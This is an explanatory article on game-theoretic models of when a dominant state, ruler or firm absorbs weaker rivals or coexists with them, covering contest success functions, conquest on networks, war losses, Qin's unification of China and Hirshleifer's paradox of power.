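# Absorption or coexistence: game theory on when a dominant agent takes over weaker ones

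## What counts as absorption, and what makes coexistence an equilibrium?

Game theorists have long studied agents of unequal strength with no authority above them, such as states without a world government, unregulated firms, or rulers whose territories border each other. Economists and political scientists have built formal models in which the strongest agent ends up controlling the rest, and others in which several coexist. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook ask whether competition and self-interest alone can secure every state's sovereignty when nothing outside the system enforces agreements. Much of the disagreement between models comes from a few assumptions, chiefly about how much an advantage in resources improves the odds in a fight, how heavily agents weigh the future, and whether a large unit is worth more or less than the parts that formed it.

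Absorption occurs when a stronger agent gains control of a weaker agent's resources. In coexistence, two or more agents remain independent because none of them would gain by changing the situation. Hegemony is the end point of absorption, where one agent controls all the resources in the system. Scholars of international politics often use "hegemony" more loosely to mean one state's leadership of others that keep their independence, which is compatible with coexistence.

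### Four routes to absorption

Conquest is the simplest form of absorption. In *The Strategy of Conquest*, Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch (2017) model rulers who each have a kingdom and a stock of resources and may attack their neighbours. The winner of a war takes the loser's whole kingdom, including its borders, and the loser is permanently eliminated.

A firm can also remove a rival by ruining it. *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2016) studies firms that can hold prices so low that a competitor runs out of money and leaves the market. One of its historical cases is the price war of 1824 to 1826 over steamboat passengers between New Jersey and Manhattan, in which Cornelius Vanderbilt's Union Line at one point carried passengers for free and gave them dinner. The Exchange Line, which had far fewer resources, collapsed. In a case like this, the survivor gains the rival's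 customers but not necessarily its boats.

Purchase needs the seller's consent, though the price may depend heavily on what the buyer did beforehand. In 1903, Southern Bell Telephone bought an independent competitor in Richmond, Virginia, for a third of the original asking price, after five years of heavy losses. Wiseman treats a failing firm's sale at a low price as another form of forced exit, so ruin and purchase are not clearly separate.

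The last route is gradual concession. In Fearon (1996), *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, two states bargain repeatedly over territory, and the territory each holds determines its odds of winning a later war. The state with the advantage demands a slice small enough that the other would rather give it up than fight. The gain makes the advantaged state slightly stronger, and it demands another slice. Fearon, following Thomas Schelling, calls this "salami tactics". Under some conditions, the weaker state loses all or almost all of its territory without a war.

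### The odds in a fight

Conquest and ruin depend directly on the odds of winning. Purchase and concession depend on them too, less visibly, because an agent that would surely lose a fight has little to bargain with. A contest success function is a formula that gives each side's chance of winning from the resources or effort each commits. The standard one, which comes from Gordon Tullock's work on contests for political favours, gives a side with resources x, facing a rival with resources y, the chance

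p = x^γ / (x^γ + y^γ)

The exponent γ is the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how strongly an advantage in resources raises the chance of winning. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe a derivation in which γ is higher when there is less noise between the size of a force and its performance. At γ = 0, both sides are equally likely to win, whatever their resources. As γ grows without limit, the larger side becomes certain to win. Hirshleifer (1989) points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that Lanchester's equations of military combat assume this limiting case.

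Suppose one agent holds 6 units, another holds 3, and the winner of a fight takes all 9. At γ = 2 the richer agent wins with chance 36 / (36 + 9), or 0.8, so its expected holding is 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. Other values of γ give different results:

| Decisiveness γ | Richer agent's chance | Richer agent's expected holding | Poorer agent's expected holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 67% | 6 | 3 |
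| 2 | 80% | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 94% | 8.5 | 0.5 |

At γ = 1, each agent's chance of winning equals its share of the total resources, so neither gains on average from a fight. Dziubiński and colleagues call a contest rich-rewarding when γ is above 1, because the richer agent gains on average by fighting, and poor-rewarding when γ is below 1, because the poorer agent does. They prove that rich-rewarding contests end in hegemony in their model.

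The figure of 7.2 units is an average. After such a fight, each agent holds either 9 units or nothing, even at γ = 0.5, when the fight favours the poorer side. Decisiveness determines which agent wants to fight, and the winner-takes-all rule eliminates the loser. Hirshleifer notes that p can also stand for the share of the prize each side takes. In that case, the agents end up with 7.2 and 1.8 units, and both survive.

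The formula makes two other assumptions that matter for weak agents. The first is that only the ratio of resources counts, so 6 against 3 is the same fight as 600 against 300. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative that depends only on the difference, p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x))), where k sets how much each unit of lead matters. With k = 0.5, a lead of three units gives an 82% chance of victory, whether the forces are 6 and 3 or 103 and 100. The ratio formula with γ = 2 gives the side with 103 only a 51% chance. He thought the ratio form suited an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form suited wars in which the loser has places to hide and the victor tires. The second assumption is that defending gives no advantage. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a version that weights the two sides unequally. If each unit of the poorer agent's fighting strength counts four times as much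 because it is defending, the 6-and-3 fight at γ = 2 becomes even.

Nobody seems to have a good measurement of γ. Dziubiński and colleagues say they could not find clear empirical evidence on the shape of contest success functions, but they cite Clausewitz's view that an army twice the size of its opponent almost never lost. If "almost never" means one battle in twenty, γ would be a little above 4. But Clausewitz was writing about battles, and a war leaves time between battles to recruit and find allies.

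### Equilibrium, and the weight of the future

Whether an agent would gain from a fight may depend on what the others plan to do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each agent, in which no agent would do better by changing its plan while the others keep theirs.

Under both of Hirshleifer's formulas, two agents decide how much to spend on fighting over a prize, and they split it evenly if neither spends anything. This peace cannot be an equilibrium under the ratio formula, because an agent that spends even the smallest amount against an unarmed rival wins the whole prize instead of half. It can be an equilibrium under the difference formula. For example, if the prize is worth 100 and k = 0.04, a unit of effort costs 1 but adds slightly less than 1 to an agent's expected winnings, so neither gains by arming and each keeps 50.

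Plans for a longer game may include threats, but a threat should deter nobody if its maker would not want to carry it out. Game theorists therefore often require plans to remain in equilibrium from every point the game might reach. Markov perfect equilibrium, which Maskin and Tirole (2001) set out in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, also requires that behaviour depend only on past events that still affect payoffs. If two kings have the same lands and the same neighbours as last year, they must behave as they did then, even if they have insulted each other since.

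Restricting attention to Markov perfect equilibria makes games much easier to solve, but an agent that looks only at present holdings cannot punish a rival for breaking a past treaty. Such punishment is one of the main ways in which agents might keep a peace, so a result about every Nash equilibrium, like Wiseman's, is stronger than a result about Markov perfect equilibria alone. The restriction matters little in the conquest game of Dziubiński and colleagues, because each war removes at least one ruler, so the game has a last possible fight and one can reason backwards from it. Their game ends with two or more rulers remaining only if every ruler, asked in turn, declines to attack, and that outcome is coexistence in the full sense.

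Patience is the weight an agent gives to future payoffs, measured by the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff of 1 next year is worth δ today, and a payoff of 1 every year starting now is worth 1 / (1 − δ), which is 10 at δ = 0.9 and 100 at δ = 0.99. Patience can favor either peace or war, depending on what the agent expects to follow a fight. A patient agent has more to lose from a ruined relationship, but it also gives more weight to lasting gains from victory. Suppose a war loses an agent 5 now and gains it 1 a year from next year onwards. At δ = 0.8 those gains are worth 4 today, so the agent is better off not fighting. At δ = 0.9 they are worth 9, so it is better off fighting. Garfinkel and Skaperdas similarly argue that a party that cares enough about the future may fight even though settling is better in the short run, because victory changes its position for years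 to come.

### Lasting coexistence and long pauses

Firms can all follow equilibrium strategies and still not coexist for long. Under Wiseman's conditions, which include patient firms and no new entrants, every Nash equilibrium has a price war that starts early and runs until at most one firm is left. Several firms are trading in the first month, but their coexistence is a temporary stage on the way to absorption.

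Transients can last a very long time. Suppose two states face a 1% chance each year of a war that only one of them survives. Thirty years of records would show unbroken peace about three times in four. Yet because elimination is permanent, the chance that both states still exist falls below half after 69 years and below 1% after 500. If a fallen state instead had a 1% chance each year of re-emerging, the system would contain two states about half the time in the long run. Theorists who allow for rare shocks like these ask which situations are stochastically stable, meaning that the system spends nearly all its time in them in the long run.

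A division of resources can also reproduce itself exactly and still be fragile. Fearon mentions a variant of his model in which p is the fraction of territory a side holds after a war, with bargaining resuming from there. Applying the standard formula repeatedly to the 9 units roughly illustrates what can happen. At γ = 2, an even split of 4.5 each repeats indefinitely. If a tenth of a unit moves across, making the split 4.6 and 4.4, the larger side has about 7.3 after five rounds and 8.97 after seven. At γ = 0.5, the even split also repeats, but uneven splits move towards it, so 6 and 3 become 5.3 and 3.7, then 4.9 and 4.1. These calculations involve no choices, but Fearon finds the same contrast when states do choose. Where territory has a large effect on military odds, a stable division may exist, but a tiny change in it leads to the complete or near elimination of the less favoured state.

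Elimination also changes what agents can promise or threaten. Two firms that expect to meet every year can reward and punish each other, but a firm about to go bankrupt can do neither. The standard results on cooperation in repeated games depend on these rewards and punishments. They fail in Wiseman's model because bankruptcy is what he calls an absorbing state, one that a firm can enter but never leave.

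An agent can also dominate others without eliminating them. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) models family lines that accumulate power over generations, and finds three kinds of stable long-run distribution: equal power for all, equal power among a few, and power in the hands of one. The starting distribution determines which one the society approaches. The lines without power remain in the game and could invest in it again, but they fall behind because competing with much stronger rivals stops being worth the effort. If competing took less effort, they could regain power, unlike the bankrupt firms and conquered kingdoms in the other two models.

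### Where size pays and where it does not

An agent has increasing returns when doubling its resources more than doubles what they yield. In fighting, the yield is strength, given by the term x^γ in the contest formula. Going from 3 units to 6 raises strength from 9 to 36 at γ = 2, but only from 1.7 to 2.4 at γ = 0.5. Whether the strongest agent absorbs the rest also depends on whether size is an advantage in producing things and in holding a large unit together.

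In one of Wiseman's examples, each firm's costs rise with the square of its output. With simple values for demand and cost, a lone firm earns 2, while two cooperating firms earn 2.67 between them because each produces less, at a lower cost per unit. Absorption is therefore worth more to a firm that buys its rival and keeps both plants running than to one that ruins its rival and loses the extra 0.67. Diseconomies of this size still give the rival little protection. A firm that earns 1.33, half the cooperative total, and is patient enough to ignore the cost of a price war will fight for the full 2 whenever its chance of winning is better than two in three.

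Holding a large unit together takes effort and resources. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) describes a conquest model in which no community can have more than a fixed number of direct subordinates, somewhere between 4 and 10, so a victor may have to reorganise its hierarchy to fit in the communities it annexes. A realm of 111 communities needs three tiers if the limit is 10 and five if it is 4. Garfinkel and Skaperdas reach a related conclusion about groups that compete for a prize. A single group containing everybody would be efficient if its members could commit in advance to a way of sharing the prize, but it generally isn't when managing quarrels inside the group uses up resources.

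Conflicting interests within a group can make coexistence stable where it would otherwise break down. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, treated each side as a single actor and found that agents without a ruler can keep coexisting only if decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, allowed for the collective-action problem, in which each member of a group would rather leave the fighting to the others, and found that coexistence was stable at high decisiveness too.

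The 6-and-3 example rests on the assumption that the two holdings are still worth 9 under a single owner. At γ = 2, the richer agent breaks even if the combined holding is worth 7.5. If war damage and the resources spent governing the new territory reduce its value to 7, fighting isn't worthwhile, even with a four-in-five chance of victory. At γ = 0.5, the break-even value is about 10.2, so the richer agent loses on average by fighting if the combined holding is worth 9, but gains if joining the two holdings makes them worth 11.

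## When does the stronger side gain by fighting, and why would it not stop at one rival?

The 6-and-3 example had only one fight. With more than two agents, the winner of a fight must decide whether to attack again, and the others must decide whether to wait to be attacked. Dziubiński and colleagues model conquest around these choices. In their model, when γ is above 1, every ruler, even the weakest, attacks at the first opportunity, and the wars continue until one ruler is left.

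### The conquest game

The kingdoms form a network, and rulers can attack only kingdoms linked to their own. A link may be a shared border or a route opened by better ships or roads.

In each round, a random draw picks one ruler, with equal chances for all. That ruler either stays at peace or attacks rivals one after another, committing everything to each fight. After a victory, the attacker adds the loser's resources to their own and moves on to the next rival, possibly one they could not reach before. After a defeat, the opponent takes everything and the round ends. If the ruler stays at peace, another draw picks one of those who have not yet had a turn, and the game ends if every ruler chooses peace.

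Rulers care only about the resources they expect to hold at the end. Fighting uses up no resources, so its only downside is the risk of defeat. If a ruler with x units attacks a rival with y and then another with z, the chance of winning both fights is p(x, y) × p(x + y, z), because the ruler adds the first rival's resources to its own before the second fight.

### Increasing returns in fighting strength

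Let f(x) be the fighting strength that x units of resources yield, so that the chance of beating a rival with y units is f(x) / (f(x) + f(y)). In the standard formula, f(x) is x^γ. The richer side gains on average from a fight if

(x + y) × f(x) / (f(x) + f(y)) > x

Multiplying out and cancelling the common term leaves y × f(x) > x × f(y), or

f(x) / x > f(y) / y

So the richer side gains exactly when its resources yield more strength per unit than the poorer side's. A contest is rich-rewarding if this is true for every pair of unequal sizes, which means that strength per unit must always rise with size (increasing returns). In the standard formula, strength per unit is x^(γ − 1), which rises with x only if γ is above 1. At γ = 2, a ruler with 6 units has a strength of 6 per unit, and a ruler with 3 units has 3 per unit.

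Under Hirshleifer's difference formula, the same contest can favour the rich at one scale and the poor at another. With k = 0.5, a ruler with 6 units who attacks one with 3 expects to end up with about 7.4. A ruler with 1 unit who attacks one with 0.5 is also twice as rich as its rival, but expects to end up with only 0.84. Dziubiński and colleagues show that the contest is rich-rewarding when every holding is above 1/k, which is 2 units here, and poor-rewarding when the holdings total less than that. If this formula is right, agents that are safe from each other while they are small could become dangerous to each other as they grow.

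### When to attack, and whom to attack first

A ruler with two rivals could attack them in turn, or wait until one had absorbed the other and then fight the winner. In a rich-rewarding contest, attacking in turn always gives a better chance of beating both. Dziubiński and colleagues call this the no-waiting property and prove that it holds exactly when f(x + y) is greater than f(x) + f(y), meaning that two forces are stronger under one owner than their separate strengths added together. Increasing returns guarantee this inequality. By attacking at once, a ruler can use the extra strength from combining forces against the second rival, instead of letting the enemy gain it.

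With the standard formula and γ above 1, the stronger side does best to attack the poorer rival first, because it can then use the spoils against the richer one.

Suppose three rulers hold 4, 2 and 1 units, all border each other, and γ is 2. If the strongest attacks the weakest first, its chance of winning is 16/17. If it wins, it has 5 units against 2, and its chance of winning the second fight is 25/29. Its chance of winning both fights is therefore 0.81. The table shows each ruler's chance of ending up alone under three plans, with the expected final holding in brackets.

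| Ruler's holding | Attacks the poorer rival first | Attacks the richer rival first | Waits until the rivals have merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% (5.68) | 78% (5.45) | 64% (4.48) |
| 2 | 29% (2.02) | 19% (1.36) | 14% (0.97) |
| 1 | 7% (0.50) | 5% (0.35) | 3% (0.19) |

Geography can change the best order of attack. Dziubiński and colleagues give the example of four kingdoms in a line, with γ again at 2. The second ruler has 2 units, the third has 2.01, and the fourth has 1. If the first ruler has less than about 1.83 units, the second should begin by attacking the first. If the first has more than about 1.84, the second does better to begin with the third, even though the third is slightly stronger, because the weak fourth kingdom lies beyond it.

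### From one victory to hegemony

The proof that rich-rewarding contests end in hegemony starts with the richest ruler and assumes that everyone else would stay at peace forever. The richest ruler gains on average from a first fight and is even further ahead after winning it, so it also gains on average from the next fight, and so on until no rivals remain. In the 4-2-1 case, a ruler who stops after winning the first fight has 5 units, while one who goes on expects about 6.

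If the other rulers fight each other, the richest ruler will later face fewer and larger opponents, which is worse by the no-waiting property. The richest ruler's best plan is therefore to attack everyone in the best order, whatever the others intend.

The other rulers can work out that somebody will attack sooner or later, so lasting peace isn't possible and waiting only gives their enemies time to grow. As long as there are at least three rulers, each one's best plan is to attack everybody at the first opportunity. Once only two are left, the poorer would rather not fight, but the richer will attack anyway.

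The weakest ruler in the 4-2-1 case holds 1 unit and expects 0.50 after attacking, so peace would be twice as good, but no one can offer it. The figure of 0.19 for waiting depends on the two larger rulers fighting each other first, when both would rather begin with the weakest. If the weakest ruler waits, it expects 0.35 if the strongest moves next and 0.50, the same as from attacking, if the middle ruler does. Waiting is therefore less harmful than the 0.19 figure would imply, but it is never better than attacking.

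Across all outcomes of the random draw, the strongest ruler ends up alone about 70% of the time, the middle ruler 24% and the weakest 6%. Their expected holdings are 4.88, 1.67 and 0.45, so only the strongest gains on average when all three choose war. The middle ruler expects 2.02 when moving first, slightly more than the original 2, but only 0.97 when the strongest moves first.

This result, Theorem 1 of *The Strategy of Conquest*, holds for every rich-rewarding contest and every connected network (one in which a chain of links joins any two kingdoms), except when there are exact ties in resources. A sparse network may delay some fights, but it doesn't prevent them. If the network consists of unconnected parts, each part ends up with its own hegemon.

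The proof assumes that nobody else can act until the attacker's whole sequence of fights is over, which gives the attacker a large advantage. Dziubiński and colleagues also studied a version in which a ruler can make only one attack before the next draw. They proved that hegemony still follows if only one ruler can beat all the others while outnumbering the opponent in every fight. The 4-2-1 case meets this condition. They have no proof for cases with several such rulers, but they calculated the equilibrium for 200,000 random examples with ten kingdoms and values of γ from 2 to 32, and all ended in hegemony.

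### The richest ruler is not always the likeliest hegemon

Dziubiński and colleagues call a ruler strong if they could attack all their rivals in some order and be richer than each opponent at the time of the attack. All other rulers are weak. The richest ruler is always strong and the poorest is always weak, but those in between may be either. With holdings of 4, 2 and 1, the middle ruler is weak, because taking over the poorest brings their holdings to only 3, which isn't enough against 4. With holdings of 4, 3 and 2, the middle ruler is strong, because they can reach 5 the same way.

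As γ grows, a weak ruler's chance of becoming the hegemon falls towards zero, while each strong ruler keeps a chance of at least one in n, where n is the number of rulers. The richest ruler doesn't necessarily have the best chance. Suppose γ is so high that the larger side almost always wins, and the holdings are 4, 3 and 2. If the richest ruler moves first, they win everything. If the ruler with 3 moves first, they take the weakest, reach 5 and beat the richest. If the weakest moves first, their best hope is to attack the ruler with 3, who wins, reaches 5 and beats the richest. The ruler with 3 therefore becomes the hegemon two times in three.

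Dziubiński and colleagues find a similar pattern in larger examples, where conquest tends to move resources from the richest and poorest kingdoms to those in the middle. This depends partly on rulers making long sequences of attacks. When they can make only one attack at a time, the richest kingdom gains the most.

A ruler's prospects also depend on their position in the network. A ruler is weak if they belong to a connected group of kingdoms whose neighbours are each richer than the whole group combined, because even a ruler who conquered the rest of the group would still be poorer than any of its neighbours. Removing links can make more rulers weak. In one example with ten kingdoms, each holding between 2 and 23 units, two rulers are weak if all the kingdoms border each other, three if there are 27 links, and four if there are only nine. At γ = 8, a ruler's prospects in these examples depend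 almost entirely on whether they are strong or weak.

### Contests that favour the poorer side

When γ is below 1, the poorer side gains on average from any fight between two rulers. But a ruler also does better to wait while rivals fight each other, because two rivals are weaker once merged than they were in total before. Each ruler might therefore want a war but hope that another ruler starts it.

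If there are only two rulers, nobody else can start the fighting, and the poorer one attacks. So in the basic model two rulers cannot coexist, whether the contest favours the rich or the poor, unless γ is exactly 1 and neither gains by fighting. Dziubiński and colleagues show that with more rulers there can be peace from the start, some war followed by peace, or war until there is a hegemon.

Fear of escalation keeps the peace. Suppose one central kingdom borders three outer ones, which don't border each other. Each outer ruler has 1 unit, the centre has 2.5, and γ is 0.5. If an outer ruler could attack the centre and then stop, the attacker would expect to hold 1.36 units. But the winner would hold 3.5, which would tempt the two remaining rulers to attack. The first attacker would have to survive two more fights, which lowers the expected holding to 0.94, below the original 1 unit. So nobody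 starts a war, though each outer ruler would gain on average if another one did.

The outcome changes with the size of the centre:

| Centre's holding | Ruler with most reason to attack | Holding at peace | Expected holding after attacking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The centre | 0.5 | 0.62 | One war, then peace |
| 2.5 | An outer ruler | 1 | 0.94 | Peace |
| 4 | An outer ruler | 1 | 1.14 | War until hegemony |

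If the central ruler starts with 0.5 units, the winner of the first war holds 1.5 units against two rulers with 1 each, and fear of escalation then keeps the three from fighting. If the central ruler starts with 4, the prize is large enough to justify fighting until one ruler holds everything. Whatever the network and the other rulers' holdings, making one ruler rich enough always leads to war until hegemony. Such wealth makes its owner a target in a poor-rewarding contest, though it would protect them in a rich-rewarding one.

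Peace is possible only for some networks and some distributions of resources, so this result is weaker than the one on hegemony. To see how common peace might be, Dziubiński and colleagues calculated the outcome for thousands of random examples with ten kingdoms, setting γ at 0.05 and then at 0.8. Peace in the first round was more common when holdings ranged from 45 to 55 units than when they ranged from 10 to 90, for both values of γ and in both dense and sparse networks.

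### When war destroys resources

In the basic model, the winner of a war gets both sides' resources. If each fight destroys a share L of those resources, the richer side gains on average only if (1 − L)(x + y) × p is greater than x.

This rules out rivals too small to be worth the damage and rivals so nearly equal that the prize doesn't make up for the risk of losing. If L is 20%, the attacker gains from even a certain victory only if the rival has more than a quarter of the attacker's resources. With the same L and γ = 16, a ruler with 10 units gains only by attacking rivals with between 2.5 and about 9.7 units.

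If γ is lower, there may be no suitable target at all. At γ = 2, the most profitable victim has about 41% of the attacker's resources, and attacking such a rival raises the attacker's expected holding by 21% when war destroys nothing. A loss of 17% cancels the gain. The same calculation for other values of γ gives the loss above which no fight pays for either side, whatever their sizes:

| Decisiveness γ | Loss above which no fight pays |
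|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 16 | 43% |

The hegemony result is much less robust near γ = 1 than the theorem alone might suggest. If fighting destroys nothing, any γ above 1 leads to war until one ruler is left, but at γ = 1.1 a small amount of damage is enough to prevent war.

Dziubiński and colleagues prove that, in a rich-rewarding contest, any given network and resources have two thresholds for losses. Below the lower threshold, Theorem 1 still holds. Above the upper one, which is never more than 50%, there is perpetual peace. In between, the outcome can depend on geography, and a small kingdom may act as a buffer between two large ones.

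In the paper's example, three kingdoms lie in a line. The rulers at the ends have 10 and 9 units, γ is 16, and each fight destroys 20% of the resources involved. If the two large kingdoms shared a border, the ruler with 10 would attack and expect to hold about 12.8. But that ruler must first conquer the middle kingdom, and the fight would destroy more than the kingdom holds. If the middle kingdom has 1.7 units, the ruler with 10 is almost certain to win but comes out with only 9.4. The next opponent, with 9, is now nearly an equal, and the expected holding at the end of the campaign is 9.6, so the ruler does better by not attacking. All three kingdoms remain at peace as long as the middle one has less than about 1.79 units. If it had 2, the ruler with 10 would attack and expect to end the campaign with about 11.

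The buffer is safe because it is poor. A small state that grew richer to defend itself could prompt a neighbour to conquer it. The buffer would also lose its protection if a new road or sea route let its neighbours attack each other directly.

But larger losses don't always make peace more likely. In the earlier example with γ = 0.5 and a centre of 2.5, fear of escalation deterred the first attack. If each fight destroys 20% of the resources involved, the survivors of a first war no longer want to continue, so an outer ruler can attack once and stop. Its expected holding is then about 1.08, compared with 1 at peace, so it attacks. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjostrom, 2020) also finds that the probability of conflict doesn't always fall as the losses from it rise, though its model is a bargaining game.

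### How much depends on the assumptions?

The assumption that the winner takes everything seems the least realistic. Dan Altman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that states increasingly take a small piece of territory quickly and then try to avoid a war, as Russia did in Crimea. Weak rulers might last longer if they lost only part of their land in a defeat.

In a 2019 version of their paper, Dziubiński and colleagues changed the rules so that a successful attacker gains only the territory under attack, and an unsuccessful one loses the territory it attacked from. Land can change hands many times before anyone is eliminated. But if there are two rulers, or if all the territories border each other, the outcome is still hegemony, even in poor-rewarding contests, where total conquest allowed some peaceful outcomes.

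With two rulers, a fight to the finish leaves one of them with everything, so their expected holdings must add up to the total. If one ruler expects to end up with less than they have now, the other expects to end up with more and will start the fight. This holds for any γ, but only if war destroys nothing. If it destroys enough, both rulers can expect to lose. On networks where some territories don't border each other, peace among three or more rulers remains possible, but only if at least one ruler holds lands that are cut off from each other.

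The same version of the paper compares the model with the unification of China. Seven states fought each other from 475 BC, and for more than a century no major state disappeared. After about 360 BC, the state of Qin introduced reforms that registered all adult men for military service and taxation. It then conquered the other six in less than ten years:

| State | Estimated army | Conquered |
|---|---|---|
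| Qin | 800,000 | – |
| Han | 300,000 | 230 BC |
| Wei | 400,000 | 225 BC |
| Chu | 800,000 | 223 BC |
| Zhao | 500,000 | 222 BC |
| Yan | 300,000 | 222 BC |
| Qi | 600,000 | 221 BC |

Dziubiński and colleagues see a tendency here to attack the weaker states first, though they acknowledge that distance also influenced Qin's choices. The tendency fits Han and Wei, but Chu had the largest army of the six and fell third, before Yan, which had one of the smallest. If we treat the armies as resources and set γ at 2, Qin's actual order gives it a 55% chance of conquering everyone, only six percentage points less than the best order, which goes from the smallest army to the largest and gives it a 61% chance.

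Qin's war with Chu fits the model less well. Qin first invaded with 200,000 men and lost to an army of about 500,000. It returned the next year with 600,000 and won. In the basic model, an attacker commits everything and one defeat is final, so Qin would have disappeared after the first invasion. A state that can survive a failed attack has more reason to try one, but its victims also have a better chance of recovering.

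The model also assumes that rulers are indifferent to risk. Suppose the ruler with 6 units in the earlier example values resources by their square root, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before. Keeping the 6 units is worth 2.45 and an 80% chance of holding 9 is worth 2.40, so this ruler prefers peace even at γ = 2. Dziubiński and colleagues point out that risk aversion has the same effect as a cost of war. A ruler who enjoyed risk, or who expected to be overthrown for failing to expand, might attack even when the odds were poor.

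The basic model also gives these rulers no way to make or enforce a treaty. In the 4-2-1 case, a treaty that gave them 4.88, 1.67 and 0.45 units without a war would leave all three as well off, on average, as fighting does. If war destroyed anything, some treaty would be better for all of them. The model leaves out defensive alliances, which Dziubiński and colleagues add only in an extension. And because resources produce nothing except fighting strength, rulers never have to choose between arming and producing goods.

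All these results depend on the value of γ, for which there is little direct evidence. Economists' usual assumption that it is no higher than 1 may not be strong evidence against the hegemony result. According to Dziubiński and colleagues, economists assume this mostly for mathematical convenience, because models in which agents pay for their armies may have no equilibrium at higher values. Their own model avoids this problem because rulers choose only whether to fight with what they already have.

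## Why can a poorer agent hold its own when fighting takes resources from production?

Rulers in the conquest game can use their resources only to fight, so the richer side always brings the larger force. Real states also have to feed people, and a farmer who becomes a soldier stops growing food. If agents can choose how much to put into fighting, the poorer side may put in as much as the richer one, which gives it an equal chance of winning.

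Economists call the trade-off between fighting and production the choice between guns and butter. Garfinkel and Skaperdas credit Trygve Haavelmo with the first formal model of it, in 1954. Few economists followed him until Jack Hirshleifer took up the subject in the late 1980s.

### The paradox of power

In the simplest version, two agents have R₁ and R₂ units of resources, which nobody can take from them. Each agent puts G units into fighting and the rest into production, where one unit of resources makes one unit of output. The agents then fight over their combined output. The first agent's expected income is its chance of winning times that output:

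V₁ = [G₁^γ / (G₁^γ + G₂^γ)] × (R₁ + R₂ − G₁ − G₂)

If the agents are indifferent to risk, the same formula applies to a peaceful division in which each agent takes a share equal to its chance of winning.

Suppose the agents have 70 and 30 units, and γ is 1. The formula then simplifies to

V₁ = 100 × G₁ / (G₁ + G₂) − G₁

The first agent should add to its forces until one more unit raises the first term by exactly one, which happens when 100 × G₂ / (G₁ + G₂)² = 1. The second agent's condition is the same but with G₁ in the numerator, so both agents put 25 units into fighting. The richer agent then produces 45 units and the poorer one 5, and each expects to get 25 of the 50 units produced.

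Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have reason to fight harder. Suppose one agent has 70 units of resources, the other has 30, and each starts by putting half into fighting. The poorer agent can then expect only 30% of the output. If it moves one more unit from production to fighting, it loses about 0.3 units of income because there is less to divide, but gains about 0.7 because its share rises. The richer agent would lose about 0.7 and gain about 0.3 from the same move, so it does better by fighting less. In equilibrium, each agent puts 25 units into fighting and can expect half of the output.

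The poorer agent gains only in relative terms here. If property were secure, neither agent would need to arm, and they would have 70 and 30 instead of 25 each. At γ = 1, the poorer agent does better than it would with secure property only if it starts with less than a quarter of the total.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that the two agents' incomes are fully equal only if the poorer agent has more than γ / (2 + γ) times the richer one's resources, which is a third at γ = 1. With 90 and 10 units, the poorer agent would like to put 25 into fighting but has only 10, so it commits all 10 and produces nothing. The richer agent's best reply is to put in 21.6. Expected incomes are then 46.8 for the richer agent and 21.6 for the poorer one. The gap still narrows from 9:1 in resources to about 2.2:1 in expected income, which Hirshleifer called the weak form of the paradox.

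Low productivity has a similar effect. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, shows that the less productive side puts more into fighting because it gives up less output by doing so. Suppose two agents have 50 units each, γ is 1, and one makes four times as much output from each unit as the other. The less productive agent puts 41.7 units into fighting, the other puts in 20.8, and the less productive agent gets two-thirds of the output. Skaperdas points to the peoples of Central Asia who repeatedly conquered richer, settled states, a pattern the historian Ibn Khaldun used as the basis for a theory of historical cycles. But he warns against treating productivity and power as always opposed, since the result depends partly on how the model describes production.

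### When the richer side pulls ahead

Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains in relative income only when decisiveness is high enough. The table gives both agents' expected incomes in the simple model, with the richer agent first:

| Decisiveness γ | Starting with 70 and 30 | Ratio of incomes | Starting with 90 and 10 | Ratio of incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3 and 33.3 | 1.0 | 41.3 and 32.4 | 1.3 |
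| 1 | 25 and 25 | 1.0 | 46.8 and 21.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 20.3 and 16.6 | 1.2 | 56.4 and 11.2 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 23.1 and 9.4 | 2.5 | 65.9 and 4.8 | 13.7 |

The richer agent starts with about 2.3 times the poorer agent's resources when holdings are 70 and 30, and 9 times when they are 90 and 10. In both cases the gap narrows at γ = 2 and widens at γ = 4. The switch from narrowing to widening comes at a γ of about 3.8 in the first case and about 3 in the second. In the conquest game, where agents commit everything to each fight, the richer side gains at any γ above 1. So at γ = 2, whether the contest favours the richer side depends on whether the agents can choose how much to fight.

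Skaperdas suggests that γ was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe. If so, changes in warfare may have reduced the protection that poor states got from fighting harder. This is a judgement about military history, however, and he does not estimate γ for either period.

The poorer side also closes less of the income gap if some output is safe from seizure. Suppose each agent in the 70-and-30 case can keep half its output whatever happens, and γ is 1. Each then puts only 12.5 units into fighting, and their incomes are 47.5 and 27.5. Both do better than before, but the richer agent keeps much more of its lead. Skaperdas adds that richer agents tend to have more power when agents are risk-averse or when the two produce different goods that are more useful together.

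### Tests in the laboratory

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer*, tested the model in 24 experiments in which 279 subjects divided their resources between production and conflict. Some kept the same partner every round, while others changed partners at random. Overall, the subjects' choices were much closer to the Nash equilibrium than to the cooperative outcome, which maximizes a pair's total earnings. The experiments also supported the paradox of power.

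Subjects cooperated somewhat more than the model predicts, especially with a fixed partner. Their choices were further from the equilibrium in the sixteenth round than overall, which Durham and colleagues interpret as a sign that people were learning to cooperate.

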